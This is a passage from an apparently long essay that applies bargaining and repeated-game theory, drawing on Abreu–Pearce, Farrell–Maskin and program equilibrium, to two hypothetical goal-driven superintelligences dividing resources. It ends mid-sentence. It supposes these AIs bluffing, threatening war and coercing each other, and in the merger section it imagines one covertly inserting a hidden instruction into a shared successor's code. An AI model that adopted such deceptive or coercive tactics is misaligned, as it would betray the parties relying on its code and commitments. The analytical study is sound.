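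Inflexible types announce their strategies truthfully at the start. A rational player can imitate an inflexible type by announcing the same strategy and following it. If it later abandons that strategy, it has in effect conceded, because it has revealed that it is flexible, while its opponent might still be inflexible. Two rational players with incompatible demands therefore keep imitating inflexible types, each hoping that the other will concede first, in what game theorists call a war of attrition.

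Suppose that A demands 55, B demands 50, and both strike while they wait. B could accept A's offer and get 45 per period, but it is getting −5, so waiting costs it 50. If A gave in, B would get 50 per period, which is five better than A's offer. B is willing to wait only if A gives in often enough to make up for the cost. The rate that leaves B exactly indifferent is

r × (45 − (−5)) / (50 − 45) = 10r

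A could accept 50 but is getting 5, and it would gain five if B gave in. B's rate is therefore

r × (50 − 5) / (55 − 50) = 9r

If r is 5% a year, A gives in at a rate of 50% a year and B at a rate of 45%.

A's faster rate of giving in helps it build a reputation for being inflexible. Inflexible types never give in, so the faster a rational A would give in, the more B learns from each month in which A doesn't. A's reputation therefore grows at the rate 10r, while B's grows at 9r.

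A player that becomes certain its opponent is inflexible has no reason to keep waiting. In equilibrium, both players' reputations for inflexibility must reach certainty at the same moment. B's reputation grows more slowly, so it must start higher. A rational B therefore often gives in immediately, which makes a B that doesn't give in look more likely to be inflexible. If each player has a one-in-a-million chance of being inflexible after the announcements, B gives in immediately with a probability of about 75%. At one in a trillion, the probability is about 94%, and it approaches 100% as the chance of inflexibility goes to zero.

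Greedier demands do worse. If B asks for 75 units, the rates fall to about 1.7r for A and 0.7r for B, and B gives in immediately more than 99.9% of the time at one-in-a-million odds. A loses little by holding out against such a poor offer and has much to gain if B gives in, so it will wait even if B rarely gives in. A then learns very little from B's persistence. The same happens to A if it asks for too much. If A demands 60 against B's 45 while both strike, A's rate is 9r and B's is 10r, so A usually concedes.

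A also has to strike while it waits. If A demands 55 and B demands 50, and both hold, the rates of giving in are 3r for A and 4r for B, which favours B. Striking makes delay worse for B, so A has to give in faster to keep B waiting, and A's refusal to give in becomes more convincing. A's advantage comes from hurting B without hurting itself too much, as in Nash's choice of threats.

Each player can therefore secure almost its Nash share by imitating the type that demands it. Since the Nash shares use up everything available, neither can get noticeably more. Abreu and Pearce proved that this is true in every equilibrium when inflexible types are rare enough and neither side is vastly more likely than the other to be inflexible. The result barely depends on which other inflexible types exist or how likely each is.

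The result also holds when players use more elaborate tactics, such as deadlines, escalation and temporary offers. Suppose B lowers its offer to A from 50 to 49 for a while and then restores it. To keep A from accepting the 50 just before the cut, B may have to give in with a probability of up to about 17%. But as the better offer approaches, A has no reason to accept 49, so A never gives in during that period. B will wait through it only if A gives in with a probability of about 23% when the offer rises. If neither gives in, A's reputation has grown more than B's. Abreu and Pearce showed that such tactics can't overcome a player who sticks to Nash's demand and threat throughout.

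In this model, A carries out its threat without any mechanism binding it to do so, because stopping would reveal that it was bluffing and force it to accept B's terms. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, pointed out that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in a long relationship than in Nash's original game. They also gave that game a firmer foundation by formalising a suggestion about how to choose among its equilibria, which Nash had made but not pursued.

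The 2007 result is seriously limited as support for the argument from renegotiation, because its model rules out renegotiation. Once a player accepts an offer, the contract is final, so if A and B had somehow signed a contract for 50-50, it would stay at 50-50. The model predicts which terms two players will sign, but without binding contracts, many other divisions become possible again, even with a few inflexible types.

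Equal patience matters too, because the rate at which each AI must give in depends on how fast the other discounts the future. In the example above, B's demand for 50 would prevail over A's demand for 55 if A's discount rate were more than about 11% higher than B's. Two AIs with different goals might well differ by that much.

### Soft types that look tough

In *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts* (2011), the economist Alexander Wolitzky questioned the assumption that players can tell inflexible types apart from the start. He kept most of Abreu and Pearce's model but removed the announcements, so a player who faces a tough demand can't be sure whether its opponent will stick to it forever or eventually weaken.

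He illustrated the problem with a prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. In Nash's theory, both players threaten to defect, and each gets 1.

Suppose first that the only inflexible type is a tough one, which always defects, demands 1 and never accepts less. Any rational player can then secure 1 by imitating it. A rational opponent must give in by some date, because it would otherwise become convinced that it faced the tough type. Shortly before that date, the imitator would rather wait for its 1 than accept anything noticeably less, so the opponent gains nothing by holding out and should give in earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier date, so the opponent gives in immediately.

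Wolitzky then added a soft type. It also defects and demands 1, but at some random moment it accepts any offer of zero or more. Suppose that nine out of ten inflexible-looking players are soft, and that they give in at a pace that makes such a player's overall rate of giving in equal to r. The opponent can accept 1 now, or demand the whole surplus of 2 and wait. The expected value of waiting, after discounting, is

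2 × r / (r + r) = 1

Waiting is thus as good as accepting until all the soft types have given in. If r is 5% a year, that takes about 46 years. A rational player who imitated the tough type would have to keep up the act that long before a rational opponent conceded, and the 1 it finally got would be worth only 0.1 at the start.

Imitation is therefore a poor alternative to any deal that gives a player more than 0.1. Wolitzky constructed an equilibrium in which rational players first show each other that they are rational, then immediately agree on the division they both expect. This works for any division that gives each player between 0.1 and 1.9. If a player hopes for more and doesn't reveal that it is rational, its rational opponent thinks it is probably soft and waits. If 99 out of 100 inflexible-looking players are soft, the range widens to between 0.01 and 1.99.

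Making both players more patient doesn't restore Nash's division. With a discount rate of 1% a year, the soft types take about 230 years to give in, but the payoff at the end is still worth 0.1 when discounted back to the start. Only a large difference in patience would help. Wolitzky noted that a player much more patient than its opponent could outlast the doubts about it and get nearly its best possible payoff.

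The example generalizes. Wolitzky proved that for any finite game and any set of inflexible types, one can change the probabilities and add soft types so that almost every efficient division is possible again, as long as the division gives each player more than the minimum the other can force on it. The total chance of facing an inflexible-looking player stays the same, and each original type keeps at least a fixed fraction of its probability. But he stressed that the soft types must be common compared with the tough types they resemble, although both can be very rare compared with rational players.

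Nobody knows how common each type would be among superintelligences. A developer might train an AI never to accept less than a certain share, but the AI might still give in after enough losses. If a rival expected that to happen often, it could sensibly hold out even against an AI that would never give in.

The reputation argument would still fail if the agents could inspect each other's designs. Inspection would expose soft types, but also rational agents that were only pretending to be inflexible. As Wolitzky observed, a rational player can't imitate a type that can prove what it is. If each agent knew the other was rational, they would be in the setting of Abreu and Pearce's original model, where almost any efficient division is possible. To gain more from a threat, an agent would have to redesign itself so that it would actually carry the threat out.

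## The view that many divisions survive renegotiation

Two agents that cannot bind themselves to a treaty or a threat can still make a self-enforcing agreement, which each keeps for fear of retaliation. Game theorists model such agreements using repeated games. Since the 1980s they have asked which agreements would last if the players could renegotiate after every move. This question is close to a direct test of the argument from renegotiation. In most of the games they have studied, patient players can sustain any of a wide range of divisions. Power helps set the limits of that range but doesn't determine which division within it the players reach.

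### Repeated games and the folk theorem

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choices every round, with no last round, and each sees what the other has done. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. Patient players have a δ close to 1.

A plan for such a game covers every possible history, including those in which a player has cheated. It is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, whatever has happened so far, neither player could gain by departing from it while the other follows it. This rules out some empty threats, because each player must be willing to carry out a punishment if it expects the other to follow the plan.

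Under the folk theorem, patient players can sustain almost any feasible division that gives each player more than its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that the theorem always holds for two players who discount the future, if they are patient enough. Under their plan, if either player cheats, both spend a fixed number of rounds holding each other's payoffs down as far as they can, then return to the agreement. If either fails to carry out its part of the punishment, the punishment starts again.

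Suppose the paperclip AI (A) and the thumbtack AI (B) divide 100 units every year, and a war would be worth a steady 48 units a year to A and 32 to B. Either can start the war at any time, so neither can force the other below its war payoff. The folk theorem then allows any division that gives A more than 48 and B more than 32. These divisions make up the power-determined bargaining set, except for its edges, and they include wasteful ones, such as giving A 50 units and B 40 and throwing away the other ten.

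### Why mutual punishment looks incredible

Such punishments hurt both players, so the players could agree to skip them. The economist Debraj Ray gives a small example in his lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006). Two players play a game twice. They get 4 each if both choose A, 3 each if both choose B and 1 each if both choose C. Both choosing A is not an equilibrium of the single game, because a player who switches to B while the other chooses A gets 5. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing C.

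The players can still start with A if they plan to choose B in the second round after good behaviour and C after cheating. A player who cheats then gains one unit in the first round but loses two in the second. Each player gets 7 in total by keeping to the plan.

Now suppose that they can talk between the rounds. If one has cheated, both still prefer B to C, and since B is also an equilibrium, they can agree to choose it. A cheater therefore gets 5 + 3 = 8. Both players can foresee this, so they can't start with A. The best they can do is choose B twice for a total of 6 each, which is one unit less than they would get if they couldn't renegotiate.

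### Two tests for renegotiation

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) proposed two tests for plans that players could keep even if they could renegotiate at any time. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if there is never a point at which both players would be better off switching to what the same plan prescribes after a different history. Ray's plan fails this test because, after a player cheats, both players would prefer the continuation that follows good behaviour.

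The weak test compares a plan's continuations only with each other, so some poor plans pass. Repeating an equilibrium of the single game forever always passes, however bad that equilibrium is, because such a plan has only one continuation. A plan is strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and at no point would both players prefer another plan that also passes. In some games, no plan meets this standard.

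*Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* (Bernheim and Ray, 1989) independently introduced the weak test in the same year, calling it "internal consistency". It also proposed a different stronger version, in which players may keep to a set of plans that another set beats, as long as the first set also beats the second, directly or through a chain of comparisons. The idea is that nobody would abandon a plan for an alternative that is open to the same kind of objection. Some set of plans always passes this version.

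### A punishment that the victim has no reason to call off

Cooperation can survive the weak test if the victim of cheating does at least as well during the punishment as it did before. The cheater would like to return to cooperation early, but the victim wouldn't agree. Farrell and Maskin turned this idea into a general condition.

Let v1 and v2 be the average payoffs that an agreement gives the two players, each above the player's minimax payoff. Let P1 be a pair of actions for punishing player 1, and P2 a pair for punishing player 2. G1 and G2 are the players' payoffs when both carry out their parts. C1 and C2 are the most that each could get in a single round by abandoning its own part while the other kept to the punishment. Their Theorem 1 is that the agreement passes the weak test among sufficiently patient players if there are punishments such that

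C1(P1) < v1 and G2(P1) ≥ v2

C2(P2) < v2 and G1(P2) ≥ v1

The conditions require that a player expect less than its agreed payoff while it is being punished, even if it resists, and that the punisher get at least its own agreed payoff. They are also nearly necessary, since any agreement that passes the weak test must have punishments that satisfy them, except in some borderline cases where C1 can equal v1 or C2 can equal v2.

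In the proof, if player 1 cheats, the players punish it by using P1 for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreement. If player 1 resists, the count starts again. If player 2 fails to carry out its part, the players stop punishing player 1 and start punishing player 2. The number of rounds must be large enough to cancel the gain from cheating but small enough, given the players' patience, that player 1 would rather accept the punishment than keep resisting.

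In Farrell and Maskin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. If player 1 cheats, its punishment is to cooperate for one round while player 2 defects. Player 1 therefore gets 3 by cheating and −1 in the next round, instead of 2 in both. If it refuses to cooperate during its punishment, it gets 0 instead of −1, but it faces the same punishment again in the next round. Player 2 gets 3 during the punishment, which is more than its usual 2, so it has no reason to forgive early.

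This one-round penalty deters cheating if δ is at least 1/3. The threat to defect forever after any cheating works for the same values of δ, so in this game the players lose nothing by being able to renegotiate. Eric van Damme had shown this directly, but Farrell and Maskin pointed out that it isn't typical. The result holds because a player in the prisoner's dilemma can hold its rival to its minimum payoff while doing better than it could under any acceptable agreement.

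Farrell and Maskin's proof contained a mistake. To reach some payoffs, players have to alternate between actions without passing through a point that both like less than another. Farrell and Maskin thought they could always arrange this by combining one of the punishments with another pair of actions. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, gave an example in which this method fails, and repaired the proof with a different sequence of actions and a new punishment. The published correction, by Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), has slightly more demanding conditions. The faulty step would be trivial for players who could coordinate using a shared random signal, as two AIs probably could.

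### What survives among patient players

Farrell and Maskin worked out which agreements survive renegotiation in several games. The table shows the results for agreements on the Pareto frontier, where the players waste nothing. The figures are shares of the best joint payoff, except in the first row.

| Game | Each player's minimum under the weak test | Under the strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | its minimax payoff | the same |
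| Cournot duopoly | 1/9 | 1/4 |
| Advertising game | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bertrand duopoly | about 0.318 | no plan passes |
| Stone-paper-scissors variant | no efficient agreement passes | no efficient agreement passes |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the weak test rules out only borderline cases among the outcomes that the folk theorem allows. Two patient players could cooperate in half of the rounds, with player 2 exploiting player 1 in the other half. Player 1 would average 0.5 and player 2 would average 2.5. This arrangement passes both tests, even though it favors player 2 and the players are equally strong.

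In a Cournot duopoly, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Farrell and Maskin assumed that production costs nothing and that the price is 2 minus total output. Joint profit is highest, at 1, when the firms produce one unit between them. To punish firm 1, firm 2 produces a larger amount x and firm 1 produces nothing. Firm 2 then earns x(2 − x). Firm 1's best way to resist is to produce (2 − x)/2, which would earn it (2 − x)²/4. If the agreement gives firm 1 a profit of v1 and firm 2 the remaining 1 − v1, the conditions are

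(2 − x)²/4 < v1

x(2 − x) ≥ 1 − v1

Firm 2 can hold firm 1 down further by producing more, but beyond one unit this also reduces its own profit. In the limiting case, firm 1 could earn exactly v1 by resisting, which makes x equal to 2 − 2√v1. Putting this into the second condition gives

4√v1 × (1 − √v1) ≥ 1 − v1

The right-hand side is (1 − √v1)(1 + √v1), so the condition reduces to 4√v1 ≥ 1 + √v1. This gives √v1 ≥ 1/3, and therefore v1 ≥ 1/9. The limiting case doesn't count, so each firm needs more than one-ninth of the joint profit.

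At that limit, firm 2 produces 4/3 units during the punishment, which is wasteful. If the firms must maximize joint profit even during the punishment, firm 2 can produce only one unit. Firm 1 could then earn (2 − 1)²/4 = 1/4 by resisting, so each firm needs more than a quarter of the profit. In this game, the strong test also requires efficient punishments.

In a Bertrand duopoly, the firms choose prices and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. If a firm punishes its rival by setting a fixed price that would earn a profit, the rival can undercut it slightly and take nearly the same profit. The punisher therefore has to choose its price at random. To hold firm 1 to an average profit of z, firm 2 can randomize so that, with probability z/y, its price would earn more than y if not undercut. If firm 1 sets a price that would earn y, it wins the customers with probability z/y and earns z on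 average. Firm 2 earns z(1 − ln z), where ln is the natural logarithm. This has to be at least 1 − z, which requires z to be about 0.318 or more.

In the advertising game, a firm can punish a rival that advertises heavily by running an attack campaign against it. An efficient agreement yields a joint profit of 3, but a firm earns at most 2 while running the campaign. Neither firm can therefore keep more than two-thirds of the joint profit.

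These limits all come from how much one player can earn while keeping the other's payoff low. A player that could do this with little loss to itself could keep a larger share, so power affects the limits of the range. It doesn't explain why players would settle on a particular division within it.

The stone-paper-scissors variant is an exception. The winner of a round gets 1 and the loser gets 0, but if both make the same choice, both get 0. Whatever one player does, the other has a response that earns it at least as much as the first player could get, so neither can punish the other and come out ahead. Any plan that passes the weak test must therefore give both players the same payoff, which can't vary with the history. Punishment is then impossible, so the players can only play the equilibrium of the single game, where each chooses at random and averages 1/3. They could have averaged 1/2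 by taking turns to win.

In this game, the possibility of renegotiation leaves a single, wasteful outcome. But slight changes to the payoffs of this stone-paper-scissors variant are enough to give patient players an efficient plan that passes the weak test. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that patient players have such a plan in almost all two-player games with a finite number of actions.

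### No pressure towards one division

Both tests reject a plan only when the players reach a point where both would gain by changing it. Renegotiation by consent can take A and B to the Pareto frontier, where nothing is wasted. From there, no change would benefit both, so they would keep the division they had reached, whether 50-50, 58-42 or 60-40.

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, Baliga and Evans (2000) let the players pay each other in every round out of a large enough endowment. If the players are patient enough, any efficient division that gives each more than its minimax payoff passes the strong test, and every plan that passes is close to efficient. Baliga and Evans concluded that renegotiation-proofness can't be used to choose among efficient divisions.

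In their construction, a cheater pays a fine and goes through one round of punishment. After that, the players again act efficiently, but the cheater receives only slightly more than its minimum. Suppose A and B do something similar. If A cheats on a 50-50 agreement, it pays a fine, and from then on the split is 49-51. B won't agree to restore the old terms, because it now gets more. If B cheats, the split becomes 67-33. Each efficient division can last because the players can move a cheater to a different efficient division.

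This view contradicts the drift and single-division claims, at least while the balance of power stays the same. A version of the minimum claim still holds, because no party accepts less than it could guarantee itself without the other's cooperation.

The results rest on strong assumptions. A cheater must remain in the game long enough to be punished, so the results don't cover a surprise attack that leaves the victim unable to respond. The players face the same game in every round, whereas an AI might use its share of resources to become stronger. The results also assume only two players. Farrell and Maskin doubted that their tests suited three or more, because some players might renegotiate without the others.

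### Threats that hurt the threatener

If A threatens war to get more than half under a 50-50 agreement and B refuses, both would rather keep the agreement than fight, so a plan that includes this threat fails the weak test.

In Powell's model, A would back down here too. But the weak test also rules out threats that each player would carry out if it expected the other to do the same. Two AIs might attack each other's factories every year because each expected even worse treatment if it stopped. That could be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but both AIs would prefer to stop together.

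Renegotiation weakens the threat points that support power-based terms. In Nash's theory with threats, A gets more than half because failed talks would leave B worse off than A. But they would also leave both with less than they could get from a deal. Even a weapon that A can use without harming itself doesn't solve the problem if both must give up the gains from cooperation while A uses it. To pass the weak test, A's punishment of B must leave A at least as well off as the agreement did.

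A could avoid this difficulty by making its threat irrevocable, as in Nash's theory, so that no later conversation could stop the war. The tests also assume that the players know each other's payoffs, so they don't rule out the threats in Abreu and Pearce's model, where a player keeps fighting to convince its opponent that it will never give in.

Some game theorists also doubt that players would always call off a punishment that hurts them both. David Pearce, whose work Farrell and Maskin summarise, proposed that players might accept a harsh punishment if every alternative plan would need one at least as harsh. Peter DeMarzo assumed that the original agreement has the force of a social norm, so either player can insist on going back to it at any time. This makes mutual punishment credible again and, in a class of two-player games, lets patient players sustain any division that gives each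 more than its minimax payoff, as in the folk theorem.

Ray raised a different objection to the weak test. In one of his examples, the players can get 8 each by cooperating, but the game played once has equilibria that give only 1 to one player and 2 to the other. A set containing only those two outcomes passes the test. Yet if the players expected to choose between them in future, they could use that choice to reward and punish each other, and so get 8 each today. A plan may therefore pass the weak test even though the players could use the outcomes it allows to do better.

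### Proposals that backfire

Farrell and Maskin assumed that players would make any change that benefits both, and didn't model how they would negotiate it. Safronov and Strulovici (2018), in *Contestable Norms*, modelled the proposals players make and found that players might keep an agreement that both dislike.

In this model, one player may get a chance to propose a new plan at the end of each round. If the other accepts, they follow it from the next round. If the other refuses, they can respond in any way that is itself stable against further proposals. Suppose two coworkers, Ann and Bob, get 0.5 each and could get 1 each by cooperating. Ann would like to suggest this, but if both expect a refusal to lead to an arrangement that gives Bob 2 and Ann 0, Bob will refuse, so Ann says nothing. Bob also says nothing, because they expect Ann's refusal to give her 2 and him 0.

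The two AIs could get stuck this way with the 50-40 treaty that wastes ten units on border patrols, although both would prefer 55-45. If A proposes 55-45 and B refuses, they switch to 49-51. If B proposes it and A refuses, they switch to 67-33. Either way, the refuser gets more than it would by accepting, so neither makes the proposal and the patrols continue.

Safronov and Strulovici worked out exactly how much waste can survive. For each player, take the division that is best for the other player among those that give both at least their minimax payoffs. Call what the first player gets there its threshold. If the players are patient, they can sustain any feasible payoffs above both thresholds, however often they have a chance to make proposals. When those chances arise at an average rate of q per unit of time, each player must get at least

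minimax payoff + q/(2 + q) × (threshold − minimax payoff)

With no proposals, q is zero and the lower limit on each player's payoff is its minimax payoff, as in the folk theorem. At q = 2, each player must get at least the midpoint between its minimax payoff and its threshold. As proposals become very frequent, the limit approaches the threshold.

When the players' interests coincide, the threshold is the best outcome for both, and only that outcome survives frequent proposals. When they can divide resources freely, the threshold falls to the minimax payoff. For A and B, the thresholds are the war payoffs of 48 and 32, so frequent proposals wouldn't narrow the range. Payments can therefore make waste harder to remove, because they give the players an easy way to reward refusals. Baliga and Evans reached nearly the opposite conclusion about payments because their tests rule out any arrangement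 that both players would gain by leaving for another credible one.

The result depends on what the players expect after a refusal. David Miller and Joel Watson assumed instead that failed talks have no effect on later play, and found that players who can make unlimited payments reach efficient agreements. Safronov and Strulovici pointed out that people sometimes punish those who suggest changes to a tradition, but it is less clear why two AIs with no shared history would expect a helpful proposal to count against its proposer. If they did expect this, an agreement could last even though both sides wanted to change it, and its survival would show very little about their relative power.

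### Precedent and equal division

The models so far leave out the possibility that a demand could pay off for a long time by setting a precedent. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) studied two players who divide a new unit of surplus in every period. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to demanding at least half. If they commit to incompatible demands, they lose that period's surplus. If only one commits, it gets what it demanded. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last successful division, which serves as the status quo.

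Pei proved that if the game is repeated, the players are patient and the direct loss from making a commitment is small, then there are equilibria in which both players commit to exactly half of the surplus in almost every period. These equilibria exist for any initial status quo that gives each player something. They exist even though a player that once gets everything also gets a very favourable status quo, which might be expected to favour aggression. In the single-period version, players never commit to less than the whole surplus.

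Once the status quo is equal, each player nearly always commits to demanding half, but occasionally stays flexible or demands everything. Players keep committing because staying flexible more often, though it would save the cost of committing, would risk facing a demand for everything. That demand would succeed and set a precedent that left the flexible player with almost nothing from then on. Players rarely demand everything because the demand succeeds only if the other player is flexible, and otherwise wastes a period's surplus.

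These equilibria are renegotiation-proof in the sense Pei defined for the model. As the players become more patient and give up less to make commitments, their payoffs approach the Pareto frontier under every possible status quo, so they have almost nothing to gain by renegotiating. This requirement is neither stronger nor weaker than Farrell and Maskin's tests.

Pei proved only that such equilibria exist. The same model has other equilibria in which any unequal status quo leads to the favoured side getting almost everything. Two players who start at 60-40 might therefore divide the surplus equally in nearly all later periods, or the favoured one might get nearly all of it, and both outcomes satisfy his version of renegotiation-proofness. He also assumed that the players are identical, so an equal division in his model is a division in proportion to power. The model can't show whether equal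 terms would last between a stronger agent and a weaker one.

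## The view that a binding merger ends renegotiation

In a repeated game, two agents keep an agreement because each can still punish the other. A merger takes that ability away. Suppose the paperclip AI (A) and the thumbtack AI (B) build a successor together, hand it everything they own and shut themselves down. A's 60% chance of winning a war then stops mattering, because neither agent is left to start a war or give in to the threat of one. On this view, the agents' relative power affects the terms they sign but can't change those terms after the merger.

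The merger also removes the fallback that Buchanan thought made agreements drift, because A and B wouldn't come back if the successor collapsed. The successor wouldn't want different terms either. If it maximizes an equal mix of A's and B's goals, it would expect a version of itself with other weights to do worse on that mix.

Terms that don't match the balance of power could therefore last indefinitely. A prefers half the resources to the 48 units it expects from war, so it might agree to merge on equal terms, and nobody could later demand a 58-42 split. But a merger doesn't determine the terms it makes permanent, and A is free to hold out for 58 units before it signs.

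### What a complete merger requires

Both agents must be able to check the successor's code and must know that the code they checked is the code that will run. Otherwise, A could slip in a hidden instruction to favour paperclips after a certain date, and B would not get the deal it agreed to.

The view assumes that neither agent can keep back reserves large enough to reopen the terms. A small reserve may do little harm. If the successor gives each side half of the resources and war is as destructive as before, a remnant of A would gain by attacking only if its chance of winning was above 62.5%, and its opponent would own nearly everything. But if B had handed over its weapons and A had kept its own, A's chance might well be that high. Even a weak remnant could threaten to destroy things that the successor valued.

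For the merger to end renegotiation, the successor also has to act as one agent. It would probably run as many copies or subsystems, and some might descend from A and still care only about paperclips. If that faction controlled the successor's weapons, it could bargain with the rest much as A bargained with B. Outsiders must also lack the power to undo the merger, for instance by restoring a backup of A or forcing the successor to adopt new weights.

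The handover is itself a problem because whichever agent gives up its resources first becomes vulnerable to the other. Each would like to hand over its resources only if the other does too. Game theorists have studied such conditional commitments using programs that can read each other's code.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered games in which each player submits a computer program to play for them. Each program can read the others' code before it chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could do better by changing only their own program.

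In Farrell and Maskin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives 0. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program has exactly the same text and defects otherwise. The table shows what happens when each player can submit either this program or one that always defects.

| | B submits the matching program | B submits "always defect" |
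|---|---|---|
| A submits the matching program | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A submits "always defect" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Two matching programs form an equilibrium, since a player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 0. The players cooperate in a single meeting, so they don't need the patience that repeated games require. But two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so the ability to read code allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

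A and B could arrange their handover in the same way. Each would submit a program that transfers everything to the agreed successor if the other's program is identical, and otherwise keeps its resources and prepares for war. Neither could gain by submitting a different program, as long as the successor gave each at least its war payoff. This is true whether the successor splits the resources equally, 58-42 or 67-33.

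Tennenholtz proved a similar result for games in general. The players can reach any payoffs they could get by choosing their actions independently, perhaps at random, as long as each gets at least its minimax payoff. Each program lists the agreed actions and a punishment for each player. If one player submits a different program, the other programs hold its payoff down to the minimax level.

Matching text is a fragile test, since two programs that differ by a single space would defect against each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a more robust program, DupocBot. DupocBot defects unless it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other program will cooperate with it, so no program can exploit it.

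DupocBot's behavior against a copy of itself is less obvious, since each copy seems to be waiting for the other. The AI researcher Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that the copies cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs. The proof system can establish that if there is a short enough proof that both copies cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. The logician Martin Löb showed that a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement, so the copies find their proof. Duclaux and colleagues have since put the theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

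### Better commitment allows more divisions

Tennenholtz's result leaves out some outcomes that the players could reach only by coordinating their random choices. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, covered these outcomes for two players. They replaced programs with commitment devices, which are more general. A commitment device is anything that chooses a player's action in response to the other player's device. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire either a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Both spouses do best to hire flexible lawyers, who then cooperate.

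A harder example is a game in which each player can fight or relinquish. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. Players who randomize independently can average at most 3.125 each, because they sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. If they could toss a coin to decide who fights, they would average 5 each.

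The players can run this lottery without a trusted third party. Each submits a contract and a secret number between 0 and 1. If the contracts match, the devices add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, which decides who fights. A player who picks its number at random makes the result completely random, so the other can't rig the lottery. If the contracts don't match, each player takes the fallback action it submitted, which it chose to hold down the other's payoff.

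Kalai and colleagues proved that, in any two-player game with a finite number of actions, devices like these can sustain every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its minimax payoff. The commitments are voluntary, since either player can choose to play the original game instead. This suits two superintelligences, which have no government that could force them to commit.

Commitment widens the range of lasting agreements because a punishment no longer has to appeal to the player who carries it out. In Farrell and Maskin's Cournot duopoly, a firm needs more than one-ninth of the joint profit for an efficient agreement to survive renegotiation. With binding commitments, that minimum falls to zero, because the other firm can commit to flooding the market if the first refuses to sign. In their variant of stone-paper-scissors, players who can renegotiate average only 1/3 each.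 With a binding lottery, they can get 1/2 each, or any other efficient division that gives both at least 1/3.

This counts against the single-division claim. If superintelligences are unusually good at making commitments, they can keep to more divisions than humans could, but they would still have to agree on one. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They thought the buyer and seller would probably do so if they could talk first, but their theorem doesn't predict which contract the two would choose.

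Better commitment also makes binding threats easier. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) warns that some abilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce, and both agents might rush to commit to a demand first.

### Renegotiation between programs

Programs can also renegotiate with each other before anyone acts. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines what happens when players misjudge each other and submit programs that clash. In its example, two people have AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. This can happen because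 each person may expect the other's program to give way, and so submit a program that insists on his own favourite slot.

A renegotiation program avoids some of these losses. It contains a default program, which might accept only the first slot. When it meets another renegotiation program, it computes the result of both following their defaults. If that result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. Two such programs could replace the missed meeting with the third slot, which gives each person a payoff of 1.

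DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that a player loses nothing by adding renegotiation to whatever program it would otherwise have used, as long as it is sure that the other player won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The new program makes the same demands as the old one and changes course only when both players gain, so the player has less reason to fear looking soft. If the other player might punish that willingness, the result could fail, much as helpful proposals can backfire in Safronov and Strulovici's model.

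The players still have to propose the same improvement. In a more elaborate version, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, players are willing to use programs that guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which is 1 each in the scheduling example.

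The guarantee does not help A and B. They can divide 100 units in any proportion, so some efficient outcomes give one of them nothing. If their default programs would go to war, they are guaranteed no more than their war payoffs.

They might still find an improvement that both programs would name. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention two parties who tell their delegates to replace a war over territory with a lottery that has the same odds. For A and B, a lottery over all 100 units would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 48 and 32 from fighting. This is one way to reach proportional terms without later demands, because the lottery copies the war's odds and leaves out the damage. But the programs could equally well replace the war with an even split or with 58-42, since both agents would gain from those too.

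All of this renegotiation requires consent, so the programs can turn a war into a settlement but can't change a 50-50 agreement to 58-42.

### Weights and shares

The terms of a value handshake are weights in a joint goal, and these weights can be very different from the resource shares they produce.

Suppose the successor divides 100 units and gives A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4. If both goals are linear, so that each extra unit is always worth the same, and x is the amount it spends on paperclips, the successor maximizes

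0.6x + 0.4(100 − x)

Every unit adds 0.6 if it goes to paperclips and 0.4 if it goes to thumbtacks, so the successor makes only paperclips. A gets everything if its weight is above 0.5 and nothing if its weight is below that. At exactly 0.5, the successor has no preference between divisions.

Now suppose that both goals are logarithmic, so that doubling an agent's resources is always worth the same to it. The successor maximizes

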